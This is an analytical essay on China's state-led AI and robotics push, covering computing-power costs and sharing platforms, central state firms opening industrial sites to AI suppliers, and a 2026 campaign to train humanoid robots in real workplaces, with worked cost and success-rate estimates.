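Wind and solar output also varies, and a large training job can fail if power drops for even a few seconds. A Huanqiu report from Qingdao (2026) describes a prefabricated power unit that connects a computing centre directly to renewable electricity. The unit has batteries and three separate supplies for each piece of equipment, and reportedly cuts the electricity cost of running AI models by about 30%. The company behind it, Qingdao TGOOD, is not a central SOE.

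To run a training job only during cheaper hours, engineers have to pause it in between, which they can do by saving the half-trained model and reloading it later. *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践*, a paper on a cluster of 18,432 domestic cards, reports halving the time a model takes to resume from a saved copy.

But pausing seems uneconomical when the hardware is expensive. A high-end imported server has cost as much as 2.5 million yuan, according to the People's Daily article *算力超市，让用户省钱又省心* (2026). Over a five-year life, it would lose 500,000 yuan of value a year, so leaving it idle a quarter of the time would waste 125,000 yuan a year. If it draws 10 kilowatts and power costs 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity costs about 44,000 yuan, and a 30% saving is worth about 13,000. Cheaper cards that use more power would narrow the gap, but only very different ones would close it. Choosing a good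 site therefore seems more promising than choosing when to run jobs, at least while there are enough jobs to keep the cards busy.

### Evidence of use

Sources disagree about whether there are enough computing jobs. Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of the chip designer Moore Threads, told Yang that computing is in short supply, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* also treats the shortage as a constraint on Chinese AI. But in the People's Daily article, Jing Rongwei, who helps run Hangzhou's municipal computing platform, says that some AI computing centres are less than 50% used. CAICT says that centres built by local governments and state investment companies in particular need to deliver more value.

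Li Huan, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, explains in People's Daily that some places have customers but lack power and good chips, while others have built centres but lack steady customers, network links or technical support. A sharing platform could help, provided users can run their software on whichever cards are free.

The published figures do not show how much Huanxin is used. A partner may supply cards or models without training anything, and a model in the library may have no downloads. The closest figure is C114's statement that the platform has served more than a hundred central SOEs and universities, well short of the 280 partners, and "served" could mean anything from a demonstration to a month of training. The numbers also come from SASAC and China Mobile, which both want the platform to look successful.

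The operator of Hangzhou's platform has disclosed a little more. It told People's Daily that the platform had over 400 registered users and had served about 130 small and medium-sized companies in a year and a half, and that customers were using about 50 billion tokens a day. Some of the other registered users are laboratories or larger companies, but the gap between registered users and companies served suggests that Huanxin's tenfold growth in users may overstate the growth in work done. China Mobile could show whether it does by publishing the card-hours used each month and the number of users who came back for a second job. It presumably has both figures, since it has to track which cards are free.

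## Opening state firms' operations to AI suppliers

SASAC has also pressed central SOEs to open scenarios, meaning real tasks and sites, to outside suppliers. It did so because few companies can get a prototype into a live substation or onto a coal face, even if they have the money to rent computing power.

### What a working site offers

Zhou Lisha (周丽莎), who studies state firms at Tsinghua University, argues in 李婕's People's Daily article *央企开放场景，带来哪些机会？* (2026) that laboratories can reproduce one machine fairly well but have difficulty reproducing scale, harsh conditions and rare faults. Zhou believes real industrial sites speed up the step from sample to product. According to the article, many state projects also run for decades, so a product that passes one test may find buyers across the country for years.

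The Songyuan hydrogen park, which the central SOE China Energy Engineering opened in December 2025, shows the scale of these operations. It uses renewable electricity to make hydrogen, which it turns into ammonia and methanol. People's Daily puts its capacity at more than 500 tonnes of ammonia a day. That much ammonia contains about 88 tonnes of hydrogen, which takes an average of 190 megawatts to make at roughly 52 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Wind output rises and falls, while a chemical plant runs best at a steady rate, so control software has to keep adjusting how much hydrogen is made and stored and how far the plant slows down. A software company could simulate the park, but it could hardly build one to test the simulation.

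A supplier also gains a reference for other buyers, who will trust an inspection robot more if it has already operated through a winter in State Grid's substations.

### From a task to a purchase

SASAC has not published a standard procedure, but official documents imply four steps. Suppose a factory that makes coal-mining machinery wants a robot to weld the steel supports that hold up a mine roof. The factory first publishes the task, ideally with the thickness of the plate, the time allowed per weld and the acceptable rate of bad welds. It could do so in the scenario section that SASAC added to the Huanxin Community in July 2026 to match state firms' needs with suppliers.

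Next, the factory selects a supplier. SASAC prefers an open contest, in which a state firm posts a problem and anyone may offer to solve it. Energy companies can choose a supplier more privately. In *关于发布“人工智能+”能源高价值场景清单和组织开展试点申报工作的通知*, the National Energy Administration (2026) listed 51 AI scenarios and invited energy companies to apply to run pilots. An energy company finds its AI supplier, writes a plan with it and then applies. A provincial energy authority or the head office of a central SOE must recommend the project, and each may recommend up to ten.

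The third step is testing. According to 祝, central SOEs run 190 pilot-testing platforms that offer more than 400 services to outsiders. The welding robot might start on one of these before moving to a production line.

After a test, the factory decides whether to buy. Tenders often require a record of past sales, which a new product cannot have. SASAC has set up a fast track for the first units of new equipment, the first batches of new materials and the first versions of new software. It has not said how much state firms have bought this way, or whether a successful test commits them to buy.

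### The lists of 2025 and 2026

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology (2022) and five other ministries issued guiding opinions on opening scenarios for AI in July 2022, before SASAC's campaign began. SASAC released its first list, of 40 "strategic high-value" AI scenarios, in August 2025. Economic Daily describes several, including a Sinopec platform that designs materials for separating helium and predicts their performance with an average accuracy above 90%. China Railway Construction had already used its tunnelling software on more than 20 projects. Since these systems already existed, the list served more to showcase them than to invite suppliers.

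The State Council's General Office made opening state firms' operations a national policy in November 2025. Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to accelerate creation of scenarios for new tech, products* (2025) reports that the guideline covers 22 fields in five areas and describes a path from a technical breakthrough through testing to industrial use. Under one clause, state firms, and central SOEs in particular, are to open scenarios in their main business and bring in private companies, small firms and research institutes. Global Trade Alert (2025), which monitors trade policy, classes the guideline as state aid that is "likely harmful", meaning it probably disadvantages foreign competitors. This classification is based on the type of policy, and nobody has measured the harm.

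SASAC followed with its own campaign, 场景万象 (roughly "scenarios of every kind"), on 9 July 2026. It named ten landmark scenarios and planned a first list of about 100. Only one of the ten mentions embodied AI, for use in making coal-mining machinery. Others concern natural gas supply, cruise ships and ports, so the campaign covers new technology in general. At least two of the ten, the Songyuan park and a project to simulate train designs, already had outside partners when SASAC announced them.

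A second batch of high-value AI scenarios came out later that month. By 28 September, SASAC was describing a set of 100 "benchmark" scenarios. These are probably the two batches combined, which would make the second batch 60. SASAC's plan for the July campaign also includes a list of 100, but that list is separate.

| List | Issuer | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic high-value AI scenarios | SASAC | 40 in August 2025, 100 by September 2026 |
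| Landmark scenarios open to outsiders | SASAC | 10 in July 2026, about 100 planned |
| High-value energy AI scenarios | National Energy Administration | 51 in 2026 |
| National landmark scenario projects | National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies | 136 by November 2026 |

At the September press conference, Dai Xi, SASAC's planning chief, said Huanxin had grown to more than 30,000 models and 4,000 datasets and was supporting over 30,000 developers (潘亦纯, 2026, *国务院国资委答新京报贝壳财经*). It also had a section for embodied AI. Dai added that central SOEs had built more than a hundred AI models for particular industries.

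Figures from the press conference also show how much these customers spend. *China's central SOEs set priorities in push to sharpen core competitiveness* (闫, 2026) reports that they spent 591 billion yuan on research and development in the first eight months of 2026. SASAC also planned about 2 trillion yuan of investment for the year in six kinds of network, including power grids and computing. Even a small share of that investment would transform most AI suppliers, though SASAC did not say how much would go to outside companies.

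### Designing trains and fighting tank fires

Engineers at the train maker CRRC need to know how a new nose or wheel assembly changes the airflow around a high-speed train. The usual method divides the air into many small cells and calculates the flow through each, which took days on a supercomputer. CRRC's Zhuolun Fengchi model learned from more than 20 years of the company's data how shape affects airflow, so it can estimate the airflow around a new shape directly. Economic Daily reports that the model takes 10 seconds on a single graphics processor, is about as accurate as the usual method and makes the work more than 30 times as efficient overall.

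The 30-fold gain must cover more than the calculation itself, since cutting even one day to 10 seconds is an 8,640-fold gain. If it covers the whole job of assessing a design, a job that took two days now takes about an hour and a half, most of it presumably spent preparing the shape and checking the answer. CRRC has not published the model's error. Models of this kind do worst on shapes unlike those in their training data, so engineers would be wise to run the slow method on any design they mean to build.

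刘园园 names the internet company Baidu as one of the model's co-developers and reports that the model helped CRRC develop its new high-speed train, the CR450. Baidu has many AI engineers but no archive of train designs, so it needed CRRC's data. Economic Daily's earlier account credited only CRRC. Official descriptions of scenarios can evidently leave out a supplier, which makes it hard to count the outside companies involved. CRRC has opened 61 scenarios in total.

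Robots have a larger part in one of the 136 national landmark projects, which aims to fight fires at chemical storage tanks. *场景开放项目集中亮相 拓宽民企发展空间* (汪子旭, 2026) describes a plan to combine driverless fire engines, robots and drones under one control platform. Nine organisations divide the work. A software company from the XCMG machinery group builds the platform, while Qiteng, a private company, supplies and improves explosion-proof inspection robots, which must not give off sparks that could ignite leaking gas. The participants can test their machines in real fires at two sites. Rescue teams from the Zhongyuan and Puguang gas and oil fields then try Qiteng's robots on call-outs.

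Qiteng says it had never been able to test in a real tank area of this national standard. It also gets to help write the technical standards, which may be as useful to it as the tests if later buyers adopt them. But the project has not published any results, such as how long a robot lasts near a fire or how often it loses contact. The consultancy 中投产业研究院 expects worldwide sales of such robots to reach $190 million in 2026 and $380 million in 2032, a market small enough that a few large Chinese customers could decide which makers survive.

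### How many scenarios there are

SASAC's totals for AI scenarios are inconsistent. Zhong gave a total of more than 1,000 in January 2026, but 祝 put the cumulative total at just over 800 in July. A month later, *促进央企场景开放走深走实* (张林山 and 陈怀锦, 2026) again gave a total of more than 1,000.

A cumulative total cannot fall, so either SASAC changed its definition or, as seems more likely, 祝 used an old figure. 祝 gives the count of 800 scenarios alongside figures for pilot-testing platforms that People's Daily dates to the end of 2025, and the scenario count may be even older. Neither article explains the difference, and SASAC has not published a full list that would settle the question. Both articles use the verb 布局, which can also mean planning or positioning, so some of the thousand scenarios may not be running yet.

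### Whether opening helps private firms

At the launch of the July campaign, SASAC's Pang Xiaogang said that state firms must not act alone in opening scenarios. Pang said state firms provide the scenarios, society provides the solutions, and cooperation produces the results. Wen Bin, chief economist at China Minsheng Bank, said state firms' sites can help private technology companies turn their work into products faster. Wen sees this as a way to connect state-led mobilisation with market innovation. Pang also expects state firms to gain by moving into new industries and taking Chinese equipment standards abroad.

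The evidence for better access is fairly good. Dong Yu (董煜), a planning scholar at Tsinghua, told 汪子旭 that private companies used to see many infrastructure and public-service projects they could not get into, and Qiteng's fire tests are a clear example of change. 张林山 and 陈怀锦 cite the chip designer Moore Threads, which used very large AI training jobs to get a cluster of 10,000 domestic cards working from start to finish. People's Daily reports that central SOEs had published more than 10,000 supply and demand notices by the end of 2025, involving nearly 15,000 organisations. There is much less evidence that access leads to sales. Nobody has published how many of those organisations won a contract, or how many were private.

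张林山 and 陈怀锦, who work at a research institute under the National Development and Reform Commission, support the policy, but they write that some scenarios are good for display and create little lasting demand. They also write that some smaller companies still do not know where the scenarios are or how to take part. They want open selection and transparent entry rules.

Most of the partners named in official accounts are large, such as Baidu at CRRC and the turbine maker Goldwind at Songyuan. State firms have a reason to choose large suppliers, since a grid operator needs one that will still be around to repair its software in ten years. Smaller companies may still benefit as subcontractors, as Songyuan has brought in more than 50 companies from the renewable energy supply chain. But 第一财经's *中央企业“场景万象”专项行动启动会召开* (2026) reports that partners were already signing letters of intent at the launch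 of SASAC's campaign. Some scenarios therefore had likely partners on the day SASAC publicised them, and SASAC has not said how the state firms chose those partners.

A private company that wins a contract can still run out of cash while waiting to be paid. China's *Regulations on Ensuring Payments to Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2025) require large companies to pay smaller suppliers within 60 days of delivery. If the contract makes payment depend on an acceptance test, the 60 days start when the product passes. This adds little delay for a mature product, but a new robot may need six months of adjustment before it passes.

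Suppose a supplier borrows 8 million yuan at 5% a year to produce a robot system that it sells for 10 million. Waiting eight months for payment costs it about 270,000 yuan in interest, or 13% of its margin. A young company without collateral might not get the loan. The rules show that the government considers late payment a problem, but there are no public figures on how promptly central SOEs pay the suppliers in these scenarios. SASAC could reduce the risk by having state firms pay for the test itself, in stages.

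**Data.** SASAC has not settled who owns what a scenario produces. At the campaign's launch, it asked firms to "explore" reasonable arrangements for ownership, shared results and risk. 张林山 and 陈怀锦 suggest dividing the income according to what each side contributed, how valuable the technology was and how well it worked. They also want suppliers to train models inside the owner's systems, as in Huanxin's data space.

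That would protect a grid company's maps and fault records, but the supplier also needs to keep something. If it has to leave the trained model behind, it starts almost from scratch with the next customer. If it keeps the model, the state firm may have helped train a rival's equipment. One workable compromise would leave the site's data and settings with the state firm and let the supplier reuse general improvements, though engineers cannot always separate the two inside a single neural network. For now, each supplier has to negotiate this with a customer many times its size, and small suppliers will probably accept whatever terms get them onto the site.

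## Training robots in real workplaces

A robot is harder to try out than software because it can stop a production line or injure someone. On 9 June 2026, MIIT and SASAC published a notice launching a campaign to train humanoid robots and other embodied AI in real workplaces. They addressed it to ten provinces and cities (Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan) and to the relevant central SOEs, which they did not name.

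The notice also mentions the February consortium, which official documents rarely do. MIIT and SASAC list the "AI+" embodied AI industry community among the channels they will use to publicise the campaign's best results. The consortium may not have started this modest task yet, since the results were not due until 30 November.

An official in MIIT's science department said that models, robot bodies, adaptation to particular sites and data from real robots all still fall short (郭倩, 2026, *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地*). Robots that walk steadily and handle objects precisely in a laboratory often jam or misread their surroundings when they encounter dust, temperature changes or uneven ground (佘惠敏, 2026, *人形机器人产业迈入“实习期”*).

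### The six tasks

MIIT and SASAC set six tasks:

1. Choose real workstations, service points or emergency sites and adapt them for training, with as little rebuilding as possible.
2. Form a team for each site.
3. Teach the robots the skills the job needs, and record data while doing so.
4. Test the robots, then put those that pass to regular use at the same site and at similar ones.
5. Provide standards, trained staff, finance and insurance.
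6. Write up what worked so that others can copy it.

Each of the ten provinces and cities must choose at least 20 sites and cover at least two of three fields: industry, services and specialised work such as disaster relief. Each central SOE taking part must choose at least ten sites. They had three weeks to submit plans and then five months to report results. *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI industry under nationwide programme* (Tian, 2026) describes this as less than six months to prove that the technology is viable. Because time was so short, many entries were probably projects already under way, which MIIT and SASAC allow.

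The fourth task, testing the robots, matters most for sales. The organisation that owns the site, or a third party it hires, writes the test and measures the robot's success rate, efficiency gains, safety and economic viability. Provinces and central SOEs should then introduce the successful robots at similar sites. But a state firm that has to report ten sites to SASAC may also set the pass mark and grade the test, so a third party's assessment would be more convincing.

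### Who does what in a team

Each site gets its own team, which MIIT and SASAC call an "innovation application consortium" (创新应用联合体). These are much smaller than SASAC's innovation consortia, since each works on a single job. The site's owner opens the workplace, sets numerical targets and supplies workflow data. The robot maker, or a company that adapts robots for customers, gets the machine to do the job. Model developers, parts suppliers and research institutes improve the components.

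MIIT and SASAC encourage each team to name a lead organisation and sign an agreement, but they do not require one or offer default terms for a team that cannot agree on intellectual property and how to divide the benefits.

In a battery factory, the team might have to divide up the rights to the recordings, the trained model, an improved gripper and the "skill package", meaning everything another site would need to repeat the job. The plan to spread successful robots makes the rights to the skill package more valuable and harder to agree on. A factory that has put up with months of interruptions may want a share of the revenue when the robot maker sells the same package to a competitor.

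Shanghai's application form for the campaign, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训申报书模版*, covers each partner's duties, the investment, the risks and a plan for wider use. It includes the project's expected intellectual property as a measure of performance but has no question about who will own it.

### How many sites and robots

By the end of 2026, MIIT and SASAC want more than 100 high-value scenarios and the capacity to deploy robots by the ten thousand. The first goal looks easy to meet because the ten provinces and cities must supply at least 200 sites, not counting any from central SOEs.

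In the Chinese text, the second goal is only the ability to deploy 10,000 humanoid robots. Tang (2026), in *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence*, reports it as a commercial rollout of that many by the end of the year. At ten robots per site, the number in the planning form's sample entry, such a rollout would take 1,000 sites. That would mean ten sites from each of 80 central SOEs, in addition to the provinces' 200.

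China's robot makers can arguably build that many already. 郭倩 reports that they shipped about 17,000 humanoids in 2025. According to China Daily (2026), a pilot plant that opened in Shanghai in July can make another 2,000 robots a year. The planning form also counts wheeled humanoids and four-legged robots. The number of robots still working at each site six months after their test would be a better measure than the number delivered.

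The provinces and firms had until 30 November to report, so any official totals would be very recent. Most of the evidence so far comes from robot makers, and some of it predates the campaign. 郭倩 reports that AgiBot, a Shanghai company, streamed eight hours of work on a real tablet production line in Nanchang and planned to expand to 100 robots in the third quarter. UBTech says its Walker robots are training at several leading manufacturers. Huanqiu's *开启中国机器人的“作业模式”* (2026) describes a humanoid in Shenzhen that lifts circuit boards off a conveyor and places them in a testing machine. An eight-hour broadcast is better evidence than a short clip because viewers can see the stoppages, but it covers only one shift.

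In early December, more than 100 teams tested robots in 13 events in Ma'anshan, Anhui, where the robots had to cope with clutter, changing light and low ceilings, according to Xinhua's *Out of the lab! 100+ teams test robots in 13 real-world tasks* (2026). Xinhua gives no success rates. Anhui is not one of the ten provinces and cities, although MIIT and SASAC invited others to join.

### Plugging in a battery tester

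The planning form's sample job is plugging high-voltage test connectors into battery packs and removing them. This example shows roughly what MIIT and SASAC would accept as ready for work. Workers who do this job risk injury from an electric arc. The factory makes many models in small batches, so a conventional machine would need frequent refitting, while a humanoid that can recognise different sockets and handle loose cables might not.

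At the form's limits of 15 seconds per operation and 99% success, the robot would make 240 attempts an hour and fail 2.4 times. If a worker needed five minutes to clear each failure, 100 attempts would take 30 minutes instead of 25, and one worker could look after about six robots.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reported a 96% success rate for a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. At the battery tester's pace, that rate would mean 9.6 failures an hour. If each failure took five minutes to handle, a hundred attempts would take 45 minutes, and one worker could look after only two robots. A difference of three percentage points can therefore determine whether the robot saves any labour.

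The two figures do not allow a fair comparison of the robots, however, because DeepMind reported a result from a proof of concept, while 99% is a target on a form. The tasks also differ, since a robot can often pick up a dropped part and try again, but a badly seated high-voltage plug may damage the pack. The figures also depend on what counts as an attempt. If testing one battery took four connections, a robot that made each with 99% reliability would complete the test without a failure only about 96% of the time.

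*具身智能训练场研究报告*, a study of robot training grounds by the research institute CAICT and two partners, cites the American company Generalist AI, whose GEN-1 model averaged a 99% success rate on tasks such as folding T-shirts, folding boxes and packing phones. Those tasks require dexterity, but not a connection accurate to half a millimetre and half a degree.

The form requires the robot to identify parts correctly at least 98% of the time and to succeed in at least 99% of its attempts. A robot that identifies only 98% correctly can reach 99% success only if it catches some of its mistakes and looks again, or if the team leaves failed identifications out of the count. The team should settle this before the test.

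If a robot completes 300 attempts without a failure, which takes 75 minutes, the factory can be about 95% confident that the robot's true success rate is above the 99% target, assuming failures are independent. In practice, failures probably cluster around a new battery model or a worn plug, so it would be wiser to spread the attempts over several weeks and all the battery models on the line.

### Safety, insurance and the life of a robot

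MIIT and SASAC want robots that work near people to detect collisions, limit their own force, stop in an emergency and carry a black box. For the battery tester, an interlock that keeps the power off until the plug is fully in would probably matter more than any of these. The site's owner can add such a requirement to the test. In regulated industries, officials must also consult the regulator.

The agencies want better records of each robot over its lifetime, kept in what they call its "identity card". If one robot's gripper cracks, these records could help the maker find every other robot with the same part. Provinces and firms must also watch for risks as they deploy more robots, and keep the option to upgrade or withdraw them where the technology changes quickly.

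The technical standards were not ready when the campaign began. 杨鹏岳 (2026) interviewed an official of MIIT's committee on humanoid standards, which dates from December 2025. The committee published an overall system of standards in February 2026, but in mid-July it was still presenting research on a safety framework. That framework is to cover robots from development to retirement. The sites had submitted their plans by mid-July, so many teams presumably had to write their own safety tests.

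Insurance is at an even earlier stage. In the notice, MIIT and SASAC ask provinces to explore insurance policies for humanoids but set no minimum cover. Insurers price risk from past claims, and few humanoids have worked long enough to produce any. Liability may also be hard to assign. If a leased robot burns a worker the day after a software update, the factory, the leasing company, the robot maker and the model developer could all blame one another. The black box would help establish what happened, but MIIT and SASAC don't ask for rules on who is responsible for operation and maintenance until the sixth task, when participants write up their experience.

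### Recording robot data

The main ways of recording training data for robots differ in cost and in how closely the recording matches the robot. The cost figures below come from CAICT.

| Method | What it records | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on a worker's head | The worker's view and hand movements | Tens of thousands of yuan per set | No robot joint positions or commands |
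| Handheld gripper | Images and the gripper's position and opening | Tens of thousands of yuan per set | Developers must adapt the movement to a robot arm |
| Motion capture | Movement of the body or hands | Tens of thousands to a million yuan per system | A person's body has different proportions |
| Remote operation | The robot's own images, joints, forces and commands | About 275 yuan per usable hour at scale | Occupies a robot and an operator |
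| The robot's own work | The same, with real failures and rescues | Highest | Few robots are in regular use |
| Simulation | Artificial images and movements | Low | Contact and friction are hard to reproduce |

Optical motion capture tracks a person's movements with several cameras, and software reconstructs the person's skeleton. The software then searches for joint angles that would put the robot's hand where the person's hand was. If the robot's arm is shorter or bends differently, there may be no good match, and the movement comes out distorted.

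In remote operation, the operator moves a robot with a virtual-reality headset and controllers, or with a smaller copy of its arm. The recording fits that robot exactly, but the work is slow. *DROID*, an academic dataset, has about 350 hours of recordings. Fifty people took a year to make them, an average of seven hours each.

Simulation is most useful where mistakes are dangerous or rare. Engineers can copy the battery station in software and vary the lighting, the cable and the position of the socket thousands of times without risking an electric arc. They still need real recordings to check how the plug behaves in the last few millimetres.

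Many developers combine these methods, training a model first on a large amount of human data and then on a smaller amount from the robot that will do the job. CAICT describes a Tsinghua University model, RDT2, that was trained on more than 10,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings made in homes. The researchers used the same type of camera and gripper on the handheld device as on the robots, so the model could run on new robot arms without further training.

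### What makes a recording usable

In *Acquisition, Processing and Trusted Sharing of Operational Data for Industrial Embodied Intelligence*, Wei Sha, Fei Siqi and colleagues (2026) propose storing each robot operation as one record with a clear beginning and end. For tightening a bolt, the record would contain the robot's movements, the images, the force applied, the factory's settings and the result of the quality check. A video of the operation is of limited use if nobody knows whether the bolt was tight. The four well-known public datasets they examined largely lack factory settings and quality results. They use bolt-tightening as an illustration and report no measured gain in quality or speed.

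The clocks in the cameras, force sensors and robot controllers must also be synchronised, because a model learns incorrectly if the images arrive late. *高质量数据集需求清单*, a list of datasets wanted in Beijing, includes robot-hand data with at least 30 readings a second and timing errors of no more than 16 milliseconds. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 8 millimetres in that time, which is 16 times the error allowed at the battery tester. To stay within half a millimetre, the hand would have to move at about 3 centimetres per second or less. That speed may be acceptable for the final push but not for the whole 15-second operation. Wei and colleagues recommend triggering the cameras and force sensors with the same electrical signal when contact is fast.

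They also suggest grading each record A if it is complete, calibrated and synchronised, B if it has small gaps, and C if it has serious gaps or an abnormal result. They would keep some grade C failures for training, provided the record clearly shows what went wrong and how the robot or a worker recovered. CAICT cites evidence for this from AgiBot and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, which fed results from working robots back into a model. The model's score on the steps of long tasks was nearly 50% higher than with ordinary training on demonstrations.

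Poor records are common even in published datasets. Alibaba's Qwen team checked whether the commands in several open datasets matched the movements that followed. In the RoboMIND dataset, 81% of the data from one type of arm failed the check.

### Why factories hesitate to share

The details that make factory data useful for training a robot are often the ones the company wants to keep secret. Records of thousands of bolts can reveal the correct torque, the limits of the equipment and the point at which inspectors reject a part. Wei and colleagues warn that a supplier with permission to use the records could train a model that learns these details and then sell it to a competitor. Removing the factory's name from the files would not prevent this.

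They suggest blurring sensitive settings, giving outsiders only some of the fields, auditing how outsiders use the data and limiting reuse of the trained model by contract. These measures would help, but a factory would struggle to prove that a competitor's robot had learned a setting from its data. Blurring could also make the model worse at the job, since it may need the exact torque.

Factories also worry about their equipment. Wei and colleagues propose letting outside data systems read from the machines but never control them directly. When the supplier sent a new version of the model, the factory would test it separately and could go back to the previous version if something went wrong.

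Robot companies have their own reasons for secrecy. CAICT finds that nearly every innovative company in the field has built its own data collection site, and that companies regard their recording methods as a competitive advantage. Buyers also have few ways to check a dataset before paying for it.

### The national plan for industrial datasets

China's National Data Administration, which sets data policy, published a draft plan for industrial datasets in April 2026. Georgetown's CSET (2026), which translated the draft, dates the final version to 8 June, the day before MIIT and SASAC published their notice.

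The National Data Administration's draft *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) covers fields from farming to finance, including newer ones such as embodied AI. It calls for more recordings of real machines interacting with the world, supplemented by simulation. It would also divide rights over a dataset into possession, use and operation. The battery factory, for example, might keep possession of the recordings while the robot maker gained the right to train on them, though the draft leaves the details for later.

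Two of its other proposals could help robot developers more directly. One is a common system for evaluating datasets, with results valid nationwide, so buyers would have less need to repeat the checks. The other is for state-owned enterprises and government departments to budget for data purchases, to get others used to paying for data. Central SOEs could become important customers, though they may prefer to buy data about their own industries.

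The draft sets targets through the end of 2028 but gives no numbers, mostly promising "a number of" datasets, companies and standards. China already had more than 116,000 datasets by the end of March, according to official figures in Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026). A national platform for listing and managing datasets had 1,350 by the end of May, a month after its trial began. It is unclear from either figure how many of these datasets could be used to train robots.

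### More than 70 training grounds

While officials were drafting these policies, local governments and companies were building training grounds, where robots practise in copies of factories, shops and homes. CAICT and its partners studied these sites between April and August 2026 through interviews and questionnaires with builders, operators, suppliers and users. They do not give the number of respondents. Contributors to the study include AgiBot and Galaxy General, which have data-collection sites, so they have access to good information but also an interest in official support for such sites. But the study is fairly critical of the industry, which makes its complaints more believable.

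CAICT counted more than 70 robot training grounds in operation at the end of June and another 46 under construction or planned. Of those that disclose their scenarios, 86 percent include industrial work and about a quarter include emergency or other specialised work. A ground in Beijing's Shijingshan district copies a workshop of the carmaker FAW, a central SOE. China Mobile, another central SOE, has agreed to let the robotics company Daimon use its shops as a base for collecting data.

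Training grounds tend to duplicate one another's work, choosing tasks that are easy to record and show to visitors. The household tasks are folding clothes and towels and tidying tables. CAICT wants harder ones, such as pulling a tangle of wet laundry from a machine and spreading it out to dry. Even the popular tasks have too little variety, with the same few tables and objects in similar positions.

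CAICT expects the open training grounds to be able to record roughly ten million hours of data in 2026, but it estimates that only several hundred thousand to a million hours of high-quality data are available worldwide. Part of the gap must be recordings that nobody has made yet or that companies keep to themselves, but CAICT also stresses how much raw data does not become training data. Raw data may need cleaning, labelling and conversion, which each company does differently.

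How much data robots need is uncertain. CAICT cites a forecast based on a model with 55 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.1 trillion tokens. A robot that records eight movements a second, at three tokens each, produces 86,400 tokens an hour. At that rate, collecting the data would take nearly 13 million hours, or one year's work for about 21,200 robots if each supplied two useful hours a day for 300 days. But the 20-token rule comes from language models, and the calculation counts only movements, not images. GEN-1 achieved its 99% after initial training on just over 500,000 hours, so a robot with a limited range of jobs may need far less data.

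Training grounds have no lasting business model. One of several thousand square metres costs tens of millions to about 100 million yuan to build, and robots are the largest expense. CAICT estimates that a ground that costs 50 million yuan and produces 100,000 hours of data a year would take more than three years to recover the investment, even if it sold every hour.

To pay back the investment in exactly three years, the training ground would have to make about 167 yuan on each hour of recordings after running costs. Simple recordings made without a robot sell for around 100 yuan an hour, so they could not meet that target even if they cost nothing to make. Robot recordings sell for several hundred yuan an hour, or more than 1,000, but they cost more to make. With 100 robots, each would have to produce 1,000 usable hours a year, or more than three hours every working day. If only half the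 recordings sold, the payback time would more than double, because rent and most wages would stay the same.

Some training grounds already earn money from educational visits and performances, and others are trying to sell testing services. This income may keep a site open, but robots produce little data about factory work while entertaining visitors.

### Whether the notice solves these problems

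MIIT promotes shared training spaces to avoid duplicate construction and reduce the cost of trials, according to 中国电子报 (2026). Using real workplaces should help with cost, since the battery factory already has the batteries, the testing machine and a use for the robot. It does not have to build a copy of the workplace or rely on selling the recordings.

The rules on duplication are less convincing. MIIT and SASAC tell provinces and firms to avoid crowding into the same types of scenario, and the planning form counts near-identical sites as one. This should stop a province from meeting its quota with 20 versions of the same workstation, but two provinces can still submit the same job unless somebody in Beijing compares their forms. The rule may also discourage useful repetition. A robot would learn more from ten battery factories with different lighting, cables and worn sockets than from one.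 Too little variety within a task is one of CAICT's complaints. Counting such sites separately when they share their recordings would fix this.

The notice prioritizes robots' success at the job over the number of hours recorded, which is an improvement. Working robots also produce the failures that staged demonstrations leave out. But MIIT and SASAC set no common data format or minimum quality, and they let trade secrets limit sharing, so a team could meet every target without sharing any recordings. The agencies could require each team to release at least a small sample, with sensitive settings removed, so that others could judge whether the rest was worth buying.

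Local subsidies may encourage both real factory work and easy data-collection tasks. Shanghai offers up to 10 million yuan for using embodied robots in real manufacturing, while Guizhou now funds robot data collection, according to 中国电子报. Guizhou officials estimate that China has only 500,000 hours of legally compliant data from real physical interactions and that commercial robots need tens of millions. If Guizhou pays per hour of data, it could attract more of the easy tasks that CAICT criticises.

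MIIT and SASAC also encourage leasing and payment by use, which could give robot makers a steadier income than selling data. At the battery tester, for example, a factory might pay a fixed amount for each successful operation. If each failure loses five minutes, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would complete 198 operations an hour, and one that succeeds 96% of the time would complete 128. The second robot would earn about a third less, giving its maker a good reason to find out why it fails.

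## The Robot Innovation Consortium and dependence on foreign technology

Central SOEs formed a second alliance, the Robot Innovation Consortium, six months after the February consortium. They announced it at the opening of the five-day World Robot Conference in Beijing, which ended on 23 August, according to the Beijing government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026). Unlike the first, it has a named leader, the arms maker Norinco, which runs it under SASAC's guidance. More than 100 central SOEs, private companies, universities, research institutes and industry associations belong to it, and China Mobile describes itself as a core member.

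SASAC has not explained why it chose Norinco, but the group makes both robots and robot parts. In September, its subsidiary Jianglu showed heavy-duty joints for robots and robot dogs, encoders that measure a joint's angle, and small motors for robot hands in Changsha, according to *江麓集团多款产品亮相湖南省智能机器人产业发展暨对接合作大会* (袁程 and 谭锦河, 2026). The hand motors have no iron core in the moving part, so they are light and can start and stop quickly. Jianglu says they respond within microseconds, which presumably refers to the electric current, since a robot finger can't move that fast.

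### Ten achievements and ten target uses

The consortium published two lists on the day it was founded. 黄盛 gives the ten achievements and the firm behind each:

| Firm | Achievement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Norinco | Range of embodied AI products for hazardous and other specialised work | Machine |
| CRRC | Equipment for laying cables in the deep sea | Machine |
| China Minmetals | System for setting heavy steelmaking converters in place | Machine |
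| China Railway Construction | System for assembling tunnel lining segments | Machine |
| China Aerospace Science and Technology | Integrated linear joint | Part |
| China State Shipbuilding | Planetary roller screw | Part |
| China Rare Earth Group | Magnet rings for motors | Part |
| China GRINM Group | Light aluminium structural parts | Part |
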